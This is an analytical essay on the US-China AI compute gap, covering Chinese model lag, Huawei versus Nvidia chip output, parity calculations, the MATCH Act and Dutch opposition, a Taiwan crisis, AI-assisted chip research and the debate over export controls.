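On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months from 2023 to 2025, or about 8 points at a rate of 14 points a year. This is a small gap for developers with so much less compute, and better algorithms explain much of it.

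If algorithms improve threefold a year, reaching the same result takes a third as much compute one year later and a ninth as much two years later. A year from now, training a model as good as Astra would take Horinger 113 days instead of 340. The follower benefits only if it learns of the improvements or finds them itself, and some may help only in very large runs.

Distillation also saves compute. The follower trains its model to imitate a stronger model's answers, so it doesn't have to discover good answers by trial and error. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost only $20,000 at $10 per million tokens. But the follower has to wait until the stronger model is available, and the leader can block suspicious accounts or hide the model's reasoning. Distillation can bring a follower close to the frontier, but it is much less useful for getting ahead.

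A shortage of compute does more harm to research. A developer with few chips can test fewer ideas and check fewer of them at large scale before it commits to a final run. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, slightly more than all Chinese companies combined. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in a technical paper of December 2025.

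A company with fewer chips must also serve fewer users or give slower and shorter answers. Benchmark scores don't measure this limit, because running a benchmark takes only a small cluster. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Lower prices and weaker demand may explain part of that difference, but a shortage of chips also limits how much a company can sell.

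### Months for models, years for chips

Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's in arithmetic, while Chinese models are only months behind. The lag formula shows how both can be true. If Chinese developers have the latest algorithms, the 15-fold yearly growth of effective compute applies, and even a large shortage is worth only a modest delay. If their algorithms are as many months old as their compute, only the fivefold growth of training compute counts:

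| Compute available to Chinese developers | Ratio to the other side | Lag with the latest algorithms | Lag with equally old algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources, end of 2025 | 6 | 8 months | 13 months |
| Without chips rented abroad | 10 | 10 months | 17 months |
| Chinese designers' chips only | 21 | 14 months | 23 months |
| Huawei's output against Nvidia's, 2026 | 26 | 14 months | 24 months |

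The first three rows compare China's compute with the rest of the world's 20 million H100e. All four rows assume that both sides put the same share of their compute into training.

The measured seven-month lag is close to the top of the third column. One reading is that chips matter less than the hardware gap suggests. Good algorithms spread quickly, distillation speeds this up, and a sixfold shortage of compute sets developers back less than a year. On this view, export controls can do little more than delay Chinese models by months.

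The other interpretation is that the chip gap hasn't yet fully affected Chinese models. Two thirds of the compute in ChinaTalk's total came from foreign chips, and developers trained most of the models in the seven-month average on Nvidia hardware. If China has to rely on its own chips, the ratio moves towards the values at the bottom of the table, and the lag roughly doubles even if algorithms continue to spread freely. The lag would grow further if frontier training slowed to the pace of chip sales.

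The second reading fits the origin of the chips better, but it doesn't imply that Chinese models will fall as far behind as Chinese chips. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improving threefold, a 26-fold compute shortage amounts to a lag of 19 months. The lag grows to 3.6 years, about the same as the chip lag, only if Chinese developers' algorithms fall equally far behind.

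## What would change the forecast

To match Nvidia's output of AI compute by 2030, Huawei would have to grow more than twice as fast as Nvidia every year. Even the optimistic case for Chinese memory implies slower growth than world chip sales have had recently. Apart from a war over Taiwan, a slump in American AI spending would narrow the gap the most before 2030. A ban on servicing foreign chipmaking machines in China could widen it.

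### A calculation to redo

Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 are 23 million H100e for Nvidia and 880,000 for Huawei, a ratio of roughly 25. If the leader's output grows by a factor L each year and China's by a factor C, the ratio after t years is:

ratio = 25 × (L / C)^t

Setting the ratio to 1 gives the Chinese growth needed for parity:

C = L × 25^(1/t)

If the leader grows 2.5× a year, China needs to grow 5.6× a year to gain a factor of 25 on it by 2030. That rate is 2.5 multiplied by 25^(1/t), which is 2.24 when t is 4 years. For 2035, t is 9 and the multiplier falls to 1.43, so China needs 3.6× a year.

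| Leader's yearly growth | Chinese growth for parity by 2030 | Chinese growth for parity by 2035 | Chinese growth for a tenth of the leader's output by 2030 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese output doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 3.4× | 2.1× | 1.9× | 8 |
| 1.8× | 4.0× | 2.6× | 2.3× | 16 |
| 2.1× | 4.7× | 3.0× | 2.6× | 30 |
| 2.5× | 5.6× | 3.6× | 3.1× | 61 |
| 3.0× | 6.7× | 4.3× | 3.8× | 127 |

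If chips kept getting cheaper at the present rate, the leader's AI compute would grow about 1.5× a year with flat spending and 1.8× with spending rising by 20 percent a year. Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia to 2028 implies about 2.1×, and world sales of AI compute have recently grown 2.5× a year.

In Epoch AI's optimistic memory case, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That is 14 to 20 times its 2026 output, or growth of 1.9 to 2.1× a year, so the last column approximates that case.

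China would need too many wafers to match Nvidia's output of AI compute by 2030. If Nvidia's output grows 2.5× a year, it would make about 900 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in 2030. Matching that with today's Ascend 950 would take China about 7 million wafers a month. Even if each wafer yielded four times as much compute, China would need about 1.8 million a month, more than TSMC's current total of about 1.3 million.

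Parity by 2035 is harder to dismiss, because the leader can hardly keep growing its output 2.5× a year for nine years, which would multiply it by 3,800. If the leader's growth slowed to 1.5× a year and Chinese output kept doubling annually, Chinese output would catch up in about 2037.

### What the ratio of 25 leaves out

Nvidia provides about two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and Huawei about 80 percent of China's domestic production. Scaling Nvidia's figure up to the world total and Huawei's up to all Chinese domestic production gives roughly 34 million H100e against 1.1 million, a ratio of 31. Starting from this higher ratio raises the growth needed for parity by 2030 only from 5.6× to 5.9× a year.

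Imported, smuggled and rented chips matter more. With those included, Chinese companies had about a sixth as much compute as the rest of the world at the end of 2025. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, by a research firm that specialises in China, forecasts a similar measure, the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese firms:

| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
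|---|---|---|---|
| Looser: Chinese firms rent US compute through American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Tighter: limits on renting, smuggling and H200 sales | 12 | 17 | 5 |

American policy changes the 2030 gap only from 3 to 5 if Chinese factories do well, but from 5 to 17 if they do badly. Controls on finished chips are therefore most effective when controls on tools and memory also hold.

The fast case is very demanding. To narrow the gap from 12× to 5× in three years, China's compute has to grow 1.34 times as fast as America's each year. If America's grows 2.5× a year, China's must more than triple annually. Even the slow case implies growth of about 2.2× a year, a little above Epoch AI's optimistic case for Huawei. This comparison is rough because a stock of chips and yearly output can grow at different rates for a while.

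Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely mix the two policies without committing to either, because influence in the White House keeps shifting and officials fear Chinese retaliation.

### Limits of money and electricity

At about $16,000 per H100e, Nvidia's 2026 output costs its customers some $370 billion. If output grows 2.5× a year and compute per dollar grows 1.49× a year, spending has to grow 2.5 / 1.49, or 1.68×, a year. It would reach $2.9 trillion a year by 2030 for the chips alone. Customers would need trillions in new AI revenue to justify that, so 2.5× looks more like an upper limit for the rest of the decade than a central case.

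A fall in American investment would hurt Nvidia more than Huawei. Chinese cloud companies spend about a seventh as much as American ones, and Huawei can apparently sell every AI chip it makes. If American spending stopped growing in 2027 while Chinese output doubled every year, the ratio in 2030 would be 8 instead of 61. No plausible improvement at SMIC or CXMT would change the ratio that much by then.

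In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long war in Iran would not greatly affect the AI build-out unless it escalated dramatically. Epoch did expect slower data-centre construction and less investment from the Gulf states.

Electricity is a looser constraint so far. TSMC's C.C. Wei told investors that the AI industry was short of chips rather than power, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. A rack of 72 B300s provides about 180 H100e, and its chips draw 86 kW, or roughly 0.5 kW per H100e. At that rate, Nvidia's 2026 output needs about 11 gigawatts before cooling. In 2030, 900 million H100e would need over 100 gigawatts even if chips did four times as much arithmetic per watt. Power would then become a serious limit. Public opposition might too, as Rhodium Group describes a growing backlash against data-centre construction around the November midterm elections.

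China's grid would matter much more to the forecast if American construction stalled for lack of power and Chinese chip output had meanwhile grown tenfold. JPMorganChase lists China's "vast energy infrastructure" among its strengths in AI, and the advantage is real, but it doesn't produce chips. Huawei's 880,000 H100e would need about 1.6 gigawatts at the CloudMatrix's rate of consumption, which is small for a national grid. Cheaper power also saves little per chip. An Ascend 910C in a CloudMatrix uses about 12,300 kilowatt-hours a year, including its share of the overhead, so if Chinese power were 5 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper than American power, the owner would save about $600 a year on a chip that costs over $20,000.

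### The MATCH Act and Dutch policy

Chinese fabs depend on foreign machines and spare parts, which the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would restrict. The version US lawmakers introduced in April 2026 would ban exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and name five Chinese chip firms as restricted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. It would give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. After that, Washington would apply its Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which it claims authority over foreign products that rely on American technology.

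The act is close to becoming law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text, which includes the act. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was expected to pass it within days. Just before the text was released, a senator warned that the act might slip to 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

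The final version of the defense bill's China chip restrictions is softer than the original. Chris McGuire says it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can buy today (quoted in Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

A ban on new foreign lithography machines would have little effect on AI chips before 2028. SMIC needs roughly 17 immersion machines to process 60,000 wafers a month, and Huawei's AI chips take only about a tenth of that capacity. The ban would matter more for the optimistic case for 2030, which assumes Chinese memory makers reach 2 million wafers a month. They could hardly do that without foreign machines or many domestic ones.

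A ban on servicing could act much faster. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers are already barred from servicing machines in advanced Chinese fabs, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still service them. Both keep full-time staff there to calibrate machines and change parts. Some experts think all the machines would stop working within a year without this help.

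ChinaTalk doubts that. Most of the engineers are Chinese and would stay in the country, so the fabs could hire them. Spare parts are the harder problem. A DUV machine's laser wears out, and the usual replacements come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or Gigaphoton in Japan. The original bill was vague about whether such suppliers could keep delivering. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might supply lasers instead, and unauthorised vendors already sell copies of many parts.

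If the loss of service cut the share of time that SMIC's lithography machines run from 90 to 60 percent, a line limited by lithography would lose a third of its output, and a ratio of 61 in 2030 would become 92. If the machines stopped altogether, China would make almost no advanced chips until it had its own immersion machines. A partial loss seems more likely, because fabs can stockpile parts and strip some machines to keep others running.

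If the president signs the bill in December and it keeps the 150-day deadline, allies will have until about the end of May 2027. Wafers take months to become finished chips, so any loss of AI chips would begin in late 2027.

The Dutch government is the main obstacle to the US act that would curb ASML's exports. A spokesperson for its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerdsma, planned to lobby against the act in Washington on 9 and 10 December. China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025.

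Allies defeated such a measure in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. Western European governments ordered the companies to carry on, and Washington gave in within months. ChinaTalk thinks this case is different because talks have gone on for years and the Netherlands and Japan already accept the American rule against smuggling. Washington could fine ASML or seize its assets. The harshest penalty, cutting the company off from American technology, would also hurt TSMC, which depends on ASML's machines.

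China could also retaliate by cutting off supplies. According to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), China has about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires and supplies over 5 percent of American chipmakers' equipment and materials. A lasting cut-off would slow the leader's growth as well.

The other two bills would affect who can use chips but barely change the output ratio. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling.

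Looser controls would have the largest effect if they covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM). With enough foreign HBM, Huawei could make 5 million Ascend 950s a year from about 20,600 SMIC wafers a month. Those chips would equal 2.5 million H100e, nearly three times Huawei's expected output for 2026, and the ratio would fall from about 25 to 9.

### A Taiwan crisis

A war or blockade would reduce the leading side's chip output more than any other event. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a US-China war over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 percent of world output. As of February, it did not consider war imminent.

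By the usual economic measures, China has more to lose than the United States. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. It modelled a Taiwan shock by tracing chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. A 2022 industry report, cited in *Washington's Nightmare* (Lahiri, 2026), estimated that a blockade would reduce output by 16 percent in China and 11 percent in the United States.

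These estimates cover whole economies. For AI chips alone the exposure is reversed, and the United States is more exposed than China, because TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips, mostly in Taiwan, while SMIC now makes Huawei's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* treats a conflict as a threat to the future of the American AI industry. If Nvidia lost four fifths of its output and Huawei lost none, the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's would fall from 25 to 5 within a year.

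Huawei would probably lose some output too. Chinese fabs rely on Japanese resist and on parts for ASML machines, and a war could cut off both. Each side would also keep the chips it already had. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100e, compared with 17 million elsewhere. If China then made 1.1 million more in a year and everyone else made none, the ratio would fall only from 6 to 4.4. Chinese companies would probably also lose the roughly one million H100e they rent abroad, which would put the ratio back above 6.

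A crisis would therefore slow AI everywhere at first. It would help China catch up only if Taiwanese production stayed down for several years while Chinese fabs kept running.

### AI-assisted research on chips and tools

AI systems could speed up the development of lithography machines and chip processes, but only the parts that don't wait on physical trials. The AI Futures Project notes that EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, which coding agents can already help write. Software also analyzes wafer measurements and calculates how to distort a mask so that the pattern prints correctly. Better simulation could replace some experiments, and automated laboratories could run more of them.

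Other steps also take time, such as polishing mirrors, processing test wafers and running a machine for a year to prove it is reliable.

If software can speed up a share s of a project by a factor of k, the project takes this fraction of its original time:

1 − s + s / k

ASML and its customers needed 12 years to get from late demonstration machines to 5 nm production. If AI made a third of that work five times as fast, it would take 8.8 years, and a programme that started from the same point in 2025 would finish in about 2034 instead of 2037. For China to finish by 2030, in five years, AI would have to handle work that took up at least 58 percent of the original time, even if it did that work instantly.

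AI could help sooner with yield. A fab that waits three months for results gets about four full rounds of learning a year. If each round removes 10 percent of the defects, the yield of a 400 mm² die rises from 35 to 51 percent in a year. If AI helped engineers remove 20 percent per round, the yield would reach 65 percent, and the same wafers would give nearly 30 percent more working dies. Shorter tests on a few layers would add more rounds.

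Huawei's software may benefit most from AI agents. They are well suited to rewriting programs because a developer can check within minutes whether the new version gives the right answer and runs faster. Raising the share of a chip's peak speed that programs use from 30 to 40 percent adds a third to its useful computing power without making more wafers.

The larger question is whether AI assistance favours the side with more compute. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily judge how far the result extends to other companies.

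If American models improve twice as fast and Chinese models stay seven months behind, the gap in capability doubles. Developers with more chips can also run more research agents and test more ideas. According to Rhodium Group, the central dispute in American chip policy is whether AI that builds its own successors will give the leader a decisive advantage. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls expect that it will, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others expect gradual progress.

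The advantage should be smaller in manufacturing. TSMC's engineers wait for wafers just as SMIC's do, and SMIC can aim for results that others have already achieved. Chinese models a few months behind the best are probably good enough for most of the engineering software. I expect AI to widen the gap in models before it has much effect on the gap in fabs.

AI could also help China steal designs. Chinese hackers have broken into ASML and related institutions several times, according to the AI Futures Project, which doubts that the company could keep out a determined state effort. Stolen designs would save development time, but Chinese firms would still have to manufacture precision parts such as the polished mirrors.

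### Whether export controls slow China or speed its substitution

Critics argue that the controls create the competitors they are meant to hold back. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that limits on sales would push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) explains that a protected home market helps create such competitors because guaranteed demand lets companies cut costs, pay for research and justify larger factories. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* (2026) also says that Chinese policymakers have strong incentives to build a fully self-reliant supply chain.

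The best evidence for this view comes from tools other than lithography. The AI Futures Project reports that Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning equipment have had very strong sales since the controls began. ChinaTalk considers Chinese etching and deposition machines to be at or near the level that advanced chips require. Huawei went from buying almost no chipmaking equipment to being the world's fourth-largest buyer within two years.

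Lost sales can also weaken American companies by leaving them less money for research. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025), a study for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimates that a complete break with China would cost American chip firms $77 billion in sales in the first year. In the same model, mainland Chinese firms gain only $9 billion, while South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms gain a combined $62 billion. The model therefore supports the complaint about lost revenue much better than the claim that Chinese firms would quickly replace American suppliers.

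The strongest evidence that controls slow China is in lithography and memory. Seven years after losing access to EUV, China still has no 5 nm-class chip in volume production, and Huawei puts slower memory in about half of its AI chips. The controls didn't create China's ambition to build lithography machines, which it has been trying to do since 2002, long before they were imposed. Beijing has also limited purchases of Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell, which suggests it would try to replace foreign technology with its own even under looser rules.

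Controls can slow China at first and still help it later. Suppose a control cuts Chinese output by 30 percent immediately but raises its yearly growth from 2.0× to 2.2×. China makes up the loss after:

ln(1 / 0.7) / ln(2.2 / 2.0) ≈ 3.7 years

If growth rises only to 2.05×, making up the loss takes more than 14 years. So the dispute is largely about how much a control speeds up Chinese growth and how much the next few years matter. A control that backfires in 2035 is more acceptable to people who expect decisive advances in AI by 2030 than to people who expect a contest lasting decades.

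The evidence suggests that export controls have noticeably sped up China's switch to domestic etching and deposition tools. In lithography, the controls have attracted money and talent, but a lack of optics and suppliers still holds production back. New limits on lithography parts and servicing would therefore probably slow China for longer than new limits on etching machines.

### Indicators, from most to least revealing

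| Rank | Indicator | State in late 2026 | What would change the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Domestic immersion machines processing production wafers | First five delivered, in validation at 28 nm | Repeat orders, and regular use on layers of 7 nm-class chips |
| 2 | Yield of Chinese HBM | 20 to 30 percent for HBM3E | 50 percent or more in volume production |
| 3 | Die size of new Ascend chips | About 400 mm² on the Ascend 950 | Dies of 600 mm² or more from SMIC in large numbers |
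| 4 | Measured performance of large clusters | Few published measurements | A large training run with its length, chip count and failures disclosed |
| 5 | Announcements | Frequent | Little, unless they include figures that others can check |

Production use of a domestic lithography machine would be the most informative sign because it tests optics, accuracy and reliability at once. It would also weaken every foreign control on machines and parts. Twenty machines running at half the speed of ASML's could handle about 36,000 7 nm-class wafers a month, if they were accurate enough. Repeat orders would be especially good evidence because they would reflect the fab's experience with the machine, whereas the state can make a fab accept the first one.

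Memory yield affects output more quickly. If CXMT raised its HBM3E yield from 25 to 50 percent, it would get twice as many stacks from the same wafers. Companies rarely publish yields, but they can be inferred from product choices. If Huawei began selling far more HBM versions of its chips than versions with slower memory, and teardowns found Chinese memory inside, the shortage would be easing.

The size of the dies in Huawei's Ascend 960 could also indicate whether SMIC's process has improved. The 960 probably needs about twice as much silicon as the 950, so Huawei could use four dies of about 400 mm² or two of about 800 mm². At SMIC's estimated defect density, only about 12 percent of the larger dies would work, so Huawei would be unlikely to choose them for volume production unless the process had improved a great deal. A teardown can quickly reveal the die size, though a few samples wouldn't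 show how many chips Huawei can make.

Cluster measurements show how much useful work the finished chips do. Meituan disclosed too little about its run for outsiders to calculate this. Cluster performance ranks below lithography, memory yield and die size because good software can improve it without any change in chip production.

Announcements come last. An announced machine may never reach a production line, and SMEE's immersion machine of 2023 still hasn't.
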